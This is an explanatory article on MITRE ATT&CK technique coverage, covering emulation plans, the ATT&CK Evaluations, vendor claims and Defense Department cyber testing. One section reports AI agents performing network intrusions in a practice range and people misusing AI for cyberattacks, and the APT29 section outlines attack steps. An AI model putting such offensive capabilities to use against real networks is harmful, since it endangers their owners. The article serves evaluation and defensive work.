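# MITRE ATT&amp;CK technique coverage as a score for AI intrusion agents

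## What ATT&amp;CK is and what technique coverage means

ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques and Common Knowledge) is a public catalogue of what attackers do inside computer networks. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains it and updates it about twice a year. Companies and government agencies use the catalogue to describe break-ins in a common vocabulary and to check which attacks their own security software would miss. More recently, researchers have used it to describe how much of an intrusion an AI model can carry out. Some report this as technique coverage, the share of a list of attack techniques that the model performed.

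### Origins

ATT&CK came out of FMX, a research environment for network defence that MITRE set up in 2010. The name is short for Fort Meade eXperiment, according to Computer Weekly's *MITRE ATT&CK* (2022). Blake Strom explained in Route Fifty's *MITRE's ATT&CK finds a home in the cybersecurity community* (2017) that the aim was to find better ways of detecting adversaries already at work inside a network. According to MITRE's own account, *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), researchers heavily monitored a live section of MITRE's corporate network and assumed from the start that an intruder had already got in. One team played the intruder, copying the reported behaviour of real groups, while another searched the monitoring data for traces.

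The researchers judged themselves by how well they detected documented attacker behaviour, so they needed that behaviour written down in one place. Adam Pennington, who leads ATT&CK, recalls in MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense* that it began as an Excel spreadsheet. The first model dates from September 2013 and dealt mainly with Windows. MITRE released ATT&CK to the public in May 2015, with 96 techniques under nine tactics, and later extended it to macOS, Linux and cloud services. ATT&CK originally measured a defender's progress by how many of an attacker's known actions show up in the data, and the idea of using the same list to grade the attacker came later.

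### From tactic to procedure

ATT&CK describes behaviour at four levels, and something as innocent as checking whether a computer is online runs through all of them.

In ATT&CK, a tactic is an intruder's immediate goal, and a technique is a way of reaching it. An intruder who has just taken over a machine usually knows little about it, and the tactic of finding out more is called Discovery. One Discovery technique is System Network Configuration Discovery (T1016), which means looking up how the machine connects to its network. T1016 has two sub-techniques, which are narrower versions of it. One concerns Wi-Fi, and the other is Internet Connection Discovery (T1016.001), which an intruder uses to find out whether the machine can reach their control server before trying to connect to it.

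A procedure is the way someone carried out a technique in a particular case. MITRE's *System Network Configuration Discovery* (2021) lists more than two dozen examples from real groups and malware. The hacking group HAFNIUM tried to contact Google using ping, a standard command that sends a short message to another computer and waits for a reply. Another group, Turla, used tracert, which shows the route that messages take. The malware QakBot measured download speed. All of these count as T1016.001.

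One procedure can involve several techniques, so the levels do not always nest neatly. Strom and colleagues describe an attacker who uses PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to inject code into a Windows process and read passwords from its memory. This one procedure matches three ATT&CK entries, so anyone who counts entries will count it three times.

ATT&CK arranges techniques in a matrix, with a column for each tactic. The current version, v20.1, is a revision of v20, which was released on 13 October 2026. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the Enterprise matrix, which covers office networks and cloud services, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. Mobile devices and industrial control systems have separate, smaller matrices with 78 techniques each. The October release added techniques that involve AI and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

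MITRE gives each Enterprise tactic a one-line description, which the table below paraphrases.

| Tactic | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Information for planning the attack |
| Resource Development | Resources to support the attack |
| Initial Access | A way into the network |
| Execution | To run malicious code |
| Persistence | To keep the foothold |
| Privilege Escalation | Higher permissions |
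| Stealth | To pass for normal activity |
| Defense Impairment | To break security tools, so that defenders cannot see or trust what is happening |
| Credential Access | Account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Knowledge of the surroundings |
| Lateral Movement | To move through the network |
| Collection | Data that serves the goal |
| Command and Control | Contact with the compromised machines |
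| Exfiltration | To steal data |
| Impact | To manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data |

Studies from before April 2026 refer to 14 tactics. Version 19 then split one of them, Defense Evasion, into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's April *Updates* (2026). Such revisions can change a score even when the attacker's abilities stay the same.

### A record without an order

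Read from left to right, the matrix looks like a timeline, from Reconnaissance to Impact. It isn't one. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* state that the tactics have no order and that a single intrusion may not include all of them, because an attacker's goals change along the way. An intruder might look around, steal a password, move to a second machine and start looking around again. MITRE contrasts this with the Cyber Kill Chain, a model by the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides an attack into ordered phases. (A kill chain, in general, is any model of an attack as a sequence of stages from reconnaissance to objective.)

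A ticked box in the ATT&CK matrix doesn't show how an attacker's actions depend on one another. Strom and colleagues credit ATT&CK with conveying these dependencies, and the 2020 version they describe did include some of this information. An entry under Privilege Escalation, for example, listed the permissions an attacker needed beforehand and gained afterwards. Another group at MITRE has since built a separate tool, Attack Flow, to supply what the ticked box leaves out. In *Attack Flow*, Cunningham and Robbins (2026) describe an investigator who has established that an intruder got a foothold, explored, moved to another system and took data out. The investigator has four correct labels but still doesn't know which action made the next one possible. Their tool records an intrusion as a connected sequence of actions, conditions and decision points.

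MITRE draws the catalogue's entries largely from public reports of past incidents, and adds some techniques from security research that attackers seem likely to adopt. This keeps the catalogue close to what defenders will face, but it also leaves gaps. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that victims never publicly report the vast majority of the incidents they discover. An intruder who invented a new method would also get no credit for it until MITRE added an entry.

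### Technique coverage and its three uses

Technique coverage is a fraction:

$$\text{technique coverage} = \frac{\text{number of listed techniques demonstrated}}{\text{number of techniques on the list}}$$

A coverage figure means little unless the reader knows which techniques were on the list. The list might include all 227 Enterprise techniques, the 20 that a certain criminal group favours, or whichever ones a test designer found convenient to build.

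Usage in the literature varies too. *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* (2022) defines technique coverage as the number of techniques that a security measure can mitigate, and uses a fraction only for coverage within one tactic. In the paper's example, there are three techniques, two under tactic A and one under tactic B, and a security measure stops one technique from each tactic. Its technique coverage is two. It covers half of tactic A, all of tactic B, and two thirds of the techniques overall. Its owner could still truthfully report that it addresses every tactic, so claims about the number of tactics covered are much easier to satisfy than claims about techniques.

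"Demonstrated" also needs defining. It can refer to techniques that a defender detects, that a test exercised, or that an attacker can perform, and the same percentage means something different in each case.

For a defender, a technique is covered if the security software can detect it. Detection can be partial. For Internet Connection Discovery, software that records every ping would catch HAFNIUM but miss QakBot's speed test. It would also record every technician who checked a cable, so raising an alarm each time would be useless. Strom and colleagues make the same point with ipconfig, a Windows command that displays network settings. They say that logging its use may be enough coverage, although an attacker could get the same details through PowerShell. They conclude that nobody should expect to cover all of ATT&CK, or even all the procedures of one technique, and that MITRE did not intend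 the catalogue as a checklist.

Later research supports them. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) analysed MITRE's tests of commercial security products and found that the visibility of the same technique differed greatly between rounds of testing. The paper attributes this to techniques being too coarse a unit, since two procedures for the same technique can require quite different detection abilities. Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, found that covering a given technique does not consistently mean covering the same real threats. MITRE's own researchers now want a finer unit. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, proposes counting implementations, the distinct ways of carrying out a technique. For example, an attacker can schedule a task on Windows through PowerShell or by editing the registry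 directly. If a technique has eight known implementations and a defender can detect two, Feffer would report two out of eight, where the usual coloured chart shows a single green box. The objection also applies to scoring attackers, because an attacker who can perform a technique in only one way, which the target happens to block, gets the same credit as one who can perform it in eight.

In a test, coverage means the share of the listed techniques that the testers ran. The list often comes from an emulation plan, a written sequence of steps that reproduces a real attacker group's behaviour. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat-Informed Defense Adoption Handbook* (2021) describes MITRE's library of such plans, which model how and when a named group acts as well as what it does. High coverage shows that the exercise was thorough, but not whether the defenders noticed anything. Testers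 don't always aim for high coverage. In what Strom and colleagues call red teaming, the aim is to reach a final objective undetected, so a team that can do so with five techniques has no reason to use more.

### Agents, harnesses and campaigns

The remaining use of coverage is to describe an attacker, which is increasingly an AI agent. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, reading the result of each step before choosing the next. The software around the model, called its harness or scaffold, gives it tools, a memory and a loop that keeps it running. Researchers usually run such agents in a cyber range, an isolated network built for practising attack and defence.

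*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) shows how the fraction works for an agent tested on GOAD, a deliberately vulnerable practice network built around Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. The denominator was the 14 categories of attack technique planted in the network, and a category counted as covered when records from the agent's tools confirmed it. With the harness, Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.7 scored 100%. Opus 4.6 left one attack unfinished and scored 96%, which matches half credit for one of the 14 categories. Without the harness, coverage fell to between 21% and 54%. Simple, well-known attacks still succeeded, and the gap was widest for complex, multi-step techniques.

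The score measures the model and its harness together, so quoting it for the model alone would mislead. All nine models in the study reached at least 96% with the harness, so scores on this list now barely distinguish them.

Coverage can also describe what attackers have used AI for outside the laboratory. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They matched the accounts' combined behaviour to 482 techniques and sub-techniques across all 14 tactics in the version of ATT&amp;CK then current, but the median account used 16.

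None of these counts measures chaining, which means using the result of one step to make the next step possible. A stolen password is of little use until someone logs in with it. Even a ping can be part of a chain, if the reply shows the intruder that the machine can reach the control server and the intruder then connects. A campaign is a chained series of steps that reaches the attacker's objective, such as copying a particular database. (ATT&CK also has entries called campaigns, which record real operations.) Test designers have begun to account for chaining. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes a shift from isolated tasks to cyber ranges in which an agent must combine different skills over a long sequence of actions.

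A higher count plausibly indicates a more capable intruder, but agents with the same count can differ in capability. An intruder who cannot obtain credentials may never get beyond the first machine, and one who knows many techniques has alternatives when a defence blocks the first attempt. Suppose, though, that two agents each perform the same 20 techniques. One starts every technique on a machine that the testers have prepared, with the necessary passwords supplied. The other starts with nothing and must use what it gains from each step to carry out the next. Their coverage is identical, although only the second has broken into a network.

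The misuse data also give some reason for doubt. Guru and colleagues scored each account for risk and found that the number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). However, their score measures how worrying the misuse was, and they do not claim that it predicts whether an attack would succeed.

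## MITRE's APT29 emulation plan and the ATT&CK Evaluations

An emulation plan arranges ATT&CK techniques in the order an attacker would use them, which the ATT&CK matrix does not specify. One of MITRE's best-documented plans imitates APT29, a hacking group linked to the Russian government and to the breach of the US Democratic National Committee. MITRE developed the plan for a 2019 test of commercial security products and then released it for anyone to use. Each step is labeled with the ATT&CK IDs of its techniques, so a reader can compare the attack as a sequence with the same attack as a list of techniques.

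### From threat reports to steps

MITRE began with its *APT29 Intelligence Summary*, which draws on 16 public sources and on contributions from Kaspersky, Microsoft and SentinelOne, which answered an open call. The summary covers the group's aims, targets and software, and describes two ways it operated. In "smash-and-grab" operations, APT29 collected and exfiltrated files soon after getting in, and switched to stealthier tools only if the victim looked valuable. In smaller, targeted campaigns, it used different tools and kept modifying them so they would not match published descriptions.

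MITRE's *APT29 Operations Flow* describes a scenario for each way of working. In scenario 1, a user opens a malicious file from a mass phishing campaign, and the attacker immediately takes documents. The attacker then realises that the victim is worth keeping access to, deploys stealthier tools and spreads to another machine. Scenario 2 starts with a targeted phishing email and proceeds slowly until the attacker controls the whole network.

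MITRE's *APT29 / Cozy Bear / The Dukes Emulation Plan* (2020) breaks each scenario into ten steps and cites threat reports for them. In step 3, for example, the attacker brings in a program hidden in an image file. The cited reports describe similar behavior in two pieces of APT29 malware. MiniDuke fetched extra components in GIF files, and HAMMERTOSS received commands hidden in pictures.

Other parts of the plan rest on less evidence. MITRE composed scenario 1 from reports on five malware families, so it is not the record of any one break-in. In step 12, the attacker looks for antivirus products and installed software. MITRE apparently inferred this from the names of two commands in the malware PowerDuke, "detectav" and "software", which the reports mention but don't describe. MITRE's earlier *APT3 Adversary Emulation Plan* (2018) states that best estimates fill the gaps in the intelligence.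 The order of steps in the APT29 plan is therefore an informed reconstruction, and MITRE carries out the steps with publicly available attack tools in place of most of the group's own malware.

The 20 steps contain 58 distinct technique numbers, 45 in scenario 1 and 40 in scenario 2, with 27 appearing in both. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* reports 53 techniques across 134 separately graded actions in the product test built on the plan. Renumbering may explain part of the difference, because the plan predates sub-techniques and counts PowerShell as a technique, whereas ATT&CK now treats it as a sub-technique.

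*Introducing the all-new Adversary Emulation Plan Library* explains that the three-part structure of summary, flow and plan became the model for MITRE's public Adversary Emulation Library. The library now holds full plans, which run from initial access to exfiltration, and shorter "micro" plans, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Adversary Emulation*.

### What the order adds

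Scenario 2 shows how much of an intrusion depends on connecting the techniques. It begins at step 11, when a user opens a disguised shortcut. A hidden program checks that it isn't running on a security researcher's test machine, sets itself to run whenever the computer starts, and contacts the control server. The attacker gives the program's file a false date and gathers information about the system (steps 12 and 13), then gains administrator rights and steals passwords (step 14). The attacker sets up another way back in (step 15), then uses the passwords to enter the domain controller, the server that manages accounts across the network, and copies the secret that protects its login system (step 16). The attacker then steals emails and a file (steps 17 and 18) and deletes traces of the intrusion (step 19). In step 20, the computer restarts, the hidden programs run again, and the attacker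 uses the secret to forge a login pass, enter another machine and create a new account.

Several steps in the plan work only because an earlier one succeeded.

| Step | What the attacker does | What this needs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Moves to a second machine | Credentials stolen earlier in scenario 1 |
| 10 | Returns after a restart | The service and startup file planted in step 5 |
| 16 | Enters the domain controller | Passwords from step 14 |
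| 18 | Sends a file to cloud storage | The package prepared in step 17 |
| 20 | Returns, then forges a login pass | Programs planted in steps 11 and 15, and the secret from step 16 |

Suppose that an intruder carries out both scenarios but fails completely at step 16. It then can't reach the domain controller or forge the pass in step 20. Yet every technique in step 16 also occurs elsewhere in the plan, so the intruder misses only the two techniques for forging the pass and creating the account. It scores 56 out of 58, or 97%, without taking over the network. Against the list for scenario 2 alone, it would score 34 out of 40, or 85%, despite failing that scenario's main objective.

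The list also counts actions with different purposes as a single technique. Process Discovery, for example, covers the attacker checking which programs are running to find and close an old connection (step 4), to spot a researcher's test machine (step 11) and to see whether a password-stealing job has finished (step 14).

A plan that sets out the steps in order is a limited test when the attacker is being graded, because the decisions have already been made. The user always opens the file, and the operator knows from the start which passwords will matter. An AI agent that followed the plan would show that it can carry out linked steps, but not that it could have worked out the links itself.

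### Caldera and automatic emulation

People can perform the plan by hand, but MITRE also has a program, Caldera, that runs emulations automatically. Caldera installs a small program on each target machine and sends it commands from a central server. The server holds "abilities", each a ready-made way of performing a technique. When an ability returns something useful, such as a user name or a password, Caldera stores it as a "fact" and can insert it into a later ability. A component called the planner selects what to run next. The simplest planner runs the abilities in the order listed.

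MITRE's *APT29* supplies the plan in machine-readable form, with each step matched to its equivalent in the human-readable version. A user reported on GitHub that the library's machine-readable plan included abilities that did not belong there, and offered to fix it, probably by splitting it into one file per scenario.

A more advanced planner can work out the order of abilities itself. Bounty Hunter's *Emulating an APT29 Campaign* describes a test of such a planner on the abilities from scenario 2. The testers put these in an unordered pool with all of Caldera's other abilities and attached a high reward to the scenario's last ability, which runs a command using the forged login pass. The planner built a sequence by matching the facts that some abilities produce to the facts that others need. It got into a workstation by guessing passwords, raised its permissions and took over the network.

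The planner linked abilities from the pool into a chain without changing which techniques the pool contained. It could do this because each ability came labelled with its inputs and outputs. An intruder in an unfamiliar network has to discover those relationships, which is part of what researchers now test when they put a language model in charge of an intrusion.

### How the Evaluations grade a product

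MITRE uses such plans mainly in the ATT&CK Evaluations, a series of tests that began in 2018. Security companies volunteer their products, mostly endpoint detection and response software, which records activity on computers and raises alarms. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how three teams prepare the tests. One selects real attackers and reconstructs their behaviour, another builds the tools and the victim network, and a third works out what a defender should be able to see.

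MITRE has good reason to test with a connected attack. The *Methodology Overview* from MITRE Engenuity, the MITRE foundation that used to run the programme, points out that "techniques don't get executed in a vacuum". MITRE also deliberately varies the procedures in its tests.

In a detection test, MITRE runs the whole attack without letting the product interfere, and grades each action, or sub-step, separately. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* describes the grades used up to the 2022 round. If the action is stealing a password, a product that has no record of it gets "None", and one that merely logged the event gets "Telemetry". "General" means that the product flagged the event as malicious. "Tactic" means that it also identified the purpose, here obtaining credentials, and "Technique" means that it identified the method as well. Extra labels mark alerts that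 arrived late or appeared only after someone changed the product's configuration. In a protection test, the product may block the attack, and MITRE records where it does so.

MITRE adds up the sub-steps but names no winner, explaining that organisations have different needs and that the evidence should help each choose for itself. A hospital with two security staff may prefer a product that raises a few reliable alarms, while a bank with a large team may want every detail. To produce a single score, MITRE would have to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed attack. Without a single score, though, readers have to do the weighing themselves, and *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, from the market research firm Forrester, reports that many practitioners struggle to interpret the results.

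### How a result becomes "100%"

Vendors have filled the gap with their own figures. The security company CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection coverage across all 20 steps of the 2020 round, which emulated the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* checked this claim against the published data. The 20 steps consisted of 174 sub-steps, of which CrowdStrike's product recorded 152 and raised an alarm for 64. A vendor can therefore choose to advertise the same performance as 100% of steps with something detected, 87% of sub-steps recorded, or 37% of sub-steps with an alarm.

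Sophos, another security company, advertises that its product detected 100% of sub-steps in the 2025 round and raised useful alerts for them. Of the 90 sub-steps, 86 received the top grade, "Technique". A footnote limits the claim to the "Configuration Change" run, so the figure describes the product after its settings were adjusted. The percentage also leaves out Forrester's findings that the product generated hundreds of alerts, though the console may hide some of the less serious ones, and that it blocked harmless activity in a test for false alarms.

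After the 2024 round, Forrester analyst Allie Mellen had warned buyers that a vendor that announces 100% is probably showing selected results, using settings that no real customer would use, or treating the exercise as a competition (quoted in SecurityWeek, *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations*, 2025).

### The 2025 round and what came after

The 2025 enterprise round moved closer to how intruders now operate. MITRE (2025) announced in December that the round included the programme's first emulation of an attack on cloud infrastructure. One scenario emulated Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for tricking people into giving up access and for bypassing multi-factor authentication. According to Sophos, the emulated attacker carried out an entire attack chain, which included moving from an office network into the cloud. The other scenario emulated Mustang Panda, a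 Chinese state espionage group. MITRE also tested the Reconnaissance tactic for the first time.

The grading changed too. Sophos lists the possible ratings as None, General, Tactic, Technique and Not Assessed. "Telemetry" is gone, so a product no longer earns a detection grade just for recording activity. Forrester describes seven protection tests, which measured whether a product stopped an attack before the intruder stole credentials or secured a lasting foothold. The results therefore depend on how far the intruder got through a chain of steps. MITRE dropped one of the seven tests, which involved manipulating login systems, because the attack was too hard to distinguish from ordinary administration.

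Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that 11 vendors took part in 2025, down from 30 in 2023 and 19 in 2024. Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne withdrew, saying they wanted to use their resources elsewhere. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, conceded that the team tries to make the test harder each year and doesn't always get the balance right. The 2025 results are less useful to buyers because they can't compare the participants with some of the largest suppliers.

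MITRE was planning a 2026 enterprise round before the 2025 results appeared, but it does not seem to have published any results from it as of early December 2026. Field Effect (2026), a Canadian security company, announced in May 2026 that it would take part in that year's Evaluations with its managed detection service, in which its own staff monitor a customer's network.

PIVOT, a rival test run by the British testing company SE Labs, follows each attack chain to the end. According to Poireault, this is meant to distinguish products that interrupt an attack early from those that detect it but still let the intruder gain permissions or move on. SE Labs also scores the products and gives vendors no warning of when attacks will come. It began attacking products in July 2026 and expects to publish results in January 2027. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have signed up.

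### Coverage as a measure of defence

MITRE warns defenders against using ATT&CK as a checklist and tells them not to shout "Bingo" when they have covered a technique. But staff at a company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that clients take 90% coverage to mean they are 90% secure.

Virkud and colleagues examined what such percentages consist of, using the October 2022 detection rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. A detection rule searches for a particular event, such as a certain program deleting system logs, and vendors label most rules with ATT&CK techniques. The three products had 2,251 labelled rules in total. They covered 55%, 52% and 48%, respectively, of the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK, although each product had at least one rule for 13 or all 14 of the tactics.

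Many of these rules matter little in practice. Splunk and Elastic rate each rule's risk, and analysts tend to look at high-risk alerts first. When only high-risk rules are counted, coverage falls to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic. A vendor could raise its coverage by adding rules that hardly anyone would act on.

No product had a rule for 53 of the techniques, often for good reason. The researchers judged that 21 of them had no effective method of detection, and MITRE acknowledges this in its own entries for 14. Others happen outside what the software monitors, such as when an attacker reads a company's social media pages. Full coverage would require rules that mostly produce false alarms, so a well-designed product may score lower than a careless one because its makers chose to leave those rules out.

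The products also label the same threat differently. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as a piece of malware or a known software flaw, that at least two of the products had rules for. For 19 of these, no two products shared a single technique label, and the labels matched completely for only one. For example, Elastic and Splunk watch for almost identical uses of nslookup, a standard tool for looking up internet addresses, but Elastic files its rule under Command and Control and Splunk under Exfiltration. An analyst could therefore reach different conclusions about the intruder's purpose depending on which product raised the alarm. When the researchers presented their findings to MITRE, one staff member replied that such diversity might even be a good thing. That view is reasonable if the labels serve to explain an alert, but the variation undermines any attempt to compare two products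 by counting labels.

The study's figures come from reading rules, without launching attacks, so they describe how vendors label their products but don't measure how many intruders those products would catch. The Evaluations involve actual attacks, and their data allow a closer look at chaining.

*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* used those data to rebuild the attacks of the 2022 round as graphs. Each point in a graph is an action. A line joins two actions if one started the program that carried out the other, or wrote a file that the other read. The graphs show that some actions matter far more than others. In one scenario, everything that follows depends on a Windows program loading a malicious file, so a product that misses this action has trouble connecting the later activity to the original break-in. Missing another action, in which Word loads a different malicious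 file, leaves the chain intact. The published totals count either miss as one sub-step.

For each product, the researchers then removed from each graph whatever the product had failed to record, and counted the remaining pieces. The attack touched six machines, so a product that monitored all of them should have had six pieces. For 25 of the 30 products, the recorded actions still formed the complete chains. Rapid7's record broke into 13 pieces and Cisco's into 10. The test is generous because the researchers connected the actions themselves. It shows that the evidence for a chain was available, but doesn't show that the product recognised the chain.

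The protection tests suggest that some products did not act promptly on activity they had recorded. In one attack, a Word document downloaded and ran a malicious file, which is one of the clearest warnings a defender gets. Of the 22 products, 19 had blocked the attack by that point. The other three had recorded the connected actions but blocked the attack later or not at all.

Products also seem to block attacks more reliably when they have context. MITRE split a single chain of actions from the detection test into four separate protection tests. In three of these, 73%, 55% and 68% of products blocked the attack, compared with 95% in the two tests before them. The paper concludes that isolated actions often don't look suspicious enough to stop. But the three tests also used stealthier methods, some of which imitated an ordinary administrator's work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect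 of context.

The list of techniques is still useful to a defender. MITRE recommends picking a group that poses a real threat, listing the techniques it is known to use and checking each against the protections and data already in place. Coverage then helps find gaps. A miss is more informative than a hit because it reveals a blind spot, while a product that detects a test attack may still miss the next variation.

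The Evaluations have exposed gaps of this kind. In the 2020 round, only about 40% of products recorded an intruder's encrypted traffic or the application-level messages sent to the control server, while more than 80% recorded the other command-and-control techniques. The product from AhnLab, a South Korean company, hardly monitored files, so it missed most of the Collection and Credential Access techniques. Its customers could respond by adding another source of data, whatever the order of an attacker's steps.

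## How US Defense Department cyber tests use ATT&CK and threat emulation

The US Defense Department tests whether ships, aircraft, business software and other likely targets could still perform their functions during a cyberattack, whereas MITRE's Evaluations test commercial security products. (Its newer documents call it the Department of War, the name it has used since September 2025.) The department's testers imitate real attackers, as MITRE's do. But running a whole attack on a working warship can be dangerous, so the department lets testers carry out an attack in parts and then judge the whole.

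The department tests each system in two ways. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still working on the system and can fix the problems testers find. Operational testing checks whether the system is fit for the people who will depend on it.

### How far the department relies on MITRE

The department's *Cyber Operational Test and Evaluation Guidebook*, from early 2025, lists ATT&CK as a resource for preparing tests. A tester could use it to look up how a particular group steals passwords and plan to do the same. The guidebook also covers adversarial assessments, in which a team attacks the system as an enemy would. Its data tables for these assessments cover the course of the attack and its consequences: the attack vectors, what the defenders detected, how they responded and what happened to the mission. Testers could add ATT&CK numbers to this record.

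Other documents have looser connections to ATT&CK. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2020) gives a mitre.org address for feedback, which suggests that MITRE helped produce it. Its chapter on the attack surface, meaning all the points where an intruder could try to get in, contains a diagram of the cyber kill chain. The Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) also has a kill chain diagram in its materials for preparing an exercise. ATT&CK is not a kill chain, so these diagrams are not evidence that planners use ATT&CK.

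Manual 5000.103, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), contains the current rules for developmental tests and took effect in February. It defines tactics, techniques and procedures as three increasingly detailed descriptions of an attacker's behaviour, much as ATT&CK does, but these terms are common in the field, and the manual mentions neither MITRE nor ATT&CK. Under the manual, planners are to identify attackers' methods from open, commercial and government intelligence sources. ATT&CK and MITRE's emulation plans would count as open intelligence sources, but a team could follow the manual without using either.

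The manual also has no list of techniques to measure coverage against, so two teams could test the same aircraft against lists of different lengths and both report 100% coverage.

### Choosing what to attack

Planning starts with the system's military purpose. A working group that includes testers and other specialists carries out a mission-based cyber risk assessment, which examines how an attack could stop the system's users from doing their work. The group can use a cyber table top, a wargame-like exercise with three teams. One team has a realistic military operation to carry out, another plays the attackers trying to stop it, and the third leads the exercise. Analysts then judge the risk of each attack. The example tables in the Department of War guide list "access and pivot" data separately from data on effects. A pivot is a move from one compromised part of a system to another, so the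 players have to think about how an attacker would get from the entry point to the target.

The department recommends table tops because they cost less than other risk assessments and help testers decide what to test. But the players only reason about the attack and may be wrong about what the equipment would do. In its *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025), the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR) warns its staff against using table tops in place of actual tests.

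*Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025), written by an official in the department's testing office, uses the example of a fictional system that helps dispatchers manage a fleet of emergency vehicles. The system has a central hub in the cloud, a gateway that communicates with the vehicles, and terminals for the staff. According to the example's intelligence reports, adversaries have stolen credentials, know how to attack the CAN bus (the internal network that links a vehicle's electronic parts) and are skilled at tampering with supply chains. The testers therefore prioritize attacks on the cloud hub, the CAN bus, network traffic and software patches.

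The example also rates routes into the system from 1 to 5 on how feasible an attack is and, separately, on how capable the adversary is of carrying it out.

| Route | Feasibility | Adversary | Reason for the feasibility rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the vehicle's CAN bus into the gateway | 4 | 5 | The CAN bus cannot authenticate what it receives, but the attacker needs physical access or sophisticated remote methods |
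| Through a USB port on a terminal | 1 | 4 | Administrators have disabled the ports and destroyed them with epoxy |
| Through the gateway's supplier | 5 | 5 | Test agencies have demonstrated successful supply chain attacks |
| Through the terminal's supplier | 5 | 5 | Test agencies have demonstrated successful supply chain attacks |

A list of an adversary's favourite techniques is a poor guide to testing a particular system. This adversary is good at attacks that use removable media, so the list would include that technique, but it fails on these terminals because epoxy blocks the USB port. A team that tried it would raise its coverage but learn only that the epoxy stops the attack.

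In the example's risk assessment, an attacker who gets in through the gateway could cut off the navigation data it sends to the terminals. Dispatchers would no longer see where their vehicles were, and Standard rates the impact on managing the fleet as high.

### Breadth and depth in the 2026 manual

Manual 5000.103 requires test plans to incorporate all relevant tactics, techniques and procedures that threat actors use. Coverage must therefore be broad, although planners have a lot of freedom to decide what is "relevant". The same paragraph requires them to account for the adversary's most likely and most dangerous courses of action, in the most realistic environment available. A course of action is usually a sequence, so a team can't meet this requirement just by working through a list of separate techniques.

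The Department of War manual describes 26 types of test. A vulnerability assessment searches the full attack surface for weaknesses. In "cyberspace kill chain testing", the team follows a planned scenario through the stages of an attack until it produces a planned effect. For the emergency system, the team could start with a stolen cloud password and finish when the vehicles disappear from the dispatchers' screens. Such a test might use only half a dozen techniques. The manual treats the two types as complementary, since a vulnerability assessment can inform a later kill chain test. It calls for a variety of test types but doesn't specifically require kill chain testing.

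The manual asks for "comprehensive coverage" of the system's security and resilience requirements, not of attack techniques. In Standard's example, these requirements include detecting abnormal behaviour and continuing the mission after a break-in. A system could resist nearly every technique on a long list and still fail the second requirement if a single successful attack shut it down for a week.

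Like an emulation plan, a planned scenario is limited because someone has already decided what the attacker will do. The manual partly makes up for this by having each test plan define how far the team may move freely within the system and adapt to what it finds. A team with that freedom can abandon a blocked route and look for another, as a real intruder would.

The department also forbids planners from leaving out a component because they know it will fail, and testers from changing the plan later for the same reason. Without this rule, a program manager could improve the results by removing the weakest parts from the test.

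After a test, the team reports the techniques it used, the evidence that they worked, the access it gained and what the defenders detected. It also describes how the system recovered and what the attack did to the mission. The Department of War manual accepts mission effects that the team measured, observed, anticipated or estimated. An observed effect, such as a screen that testers watched stay blank for ten minutes, is much stronger evidence than an engineer's estimate that the screen would have gone blank.

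### When successful parts add up to an attack

Paragraph 4.3.a(12) of the manual tells teams to split a test into separate events where necessary and to collect data across the steps of a kill chain. If significant risks or safety concerns rule out testing a whole kill chain, teams add results from software checks and simulations. The overall test effort must produce the data needed to evaluate the system "as if the data were derived from a single, unified test event". The manual gives no procedure for checking whether a team has met this requirement.

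Splitting a test makes sense because the parts of a new system can be ready at different times, and because testing a tampered update on an ambulance in service could endanger a patient. A laboratory also lets a team try destructive methods and restore the equipment afterwards.

Suppose that testers try an attack on the emergency system in three parts. In March, one team enters the cloud hub with a password that the test assumes was stolen. In June, a second team loads a tampered software update onto a gateway in a laboratory. In September, a third team cuts off the gateway's navigation data, and the vehicles disappear from the dispatchers' screens. All three tests succeed, but they don't yet show that someone with the password could make the vehicles disappear.

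The attacker has to end each step with whatever the next one requires. If the password used in March let its holder read vehicle records but not send out updates, the June team started with an ability that the March team never gained. Testers could check for this by recording which accounts, permissions and connections the attacker had at the start and end of each event, much as MITRE's Caldera matches its abilities.

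All the steps must also work on the same version of the system. This is hard to guarantee because the department wants developers to test, fix and test again. If they closed the hole in the cloud hub in April, no version of the system ever allowed the whole attack, despite the three successes. Evaluators can at least notice such a mismatch, because the Department of War manual requires reports to record the versions and configurations tested, and plans to include retests to confirm that fixes work.

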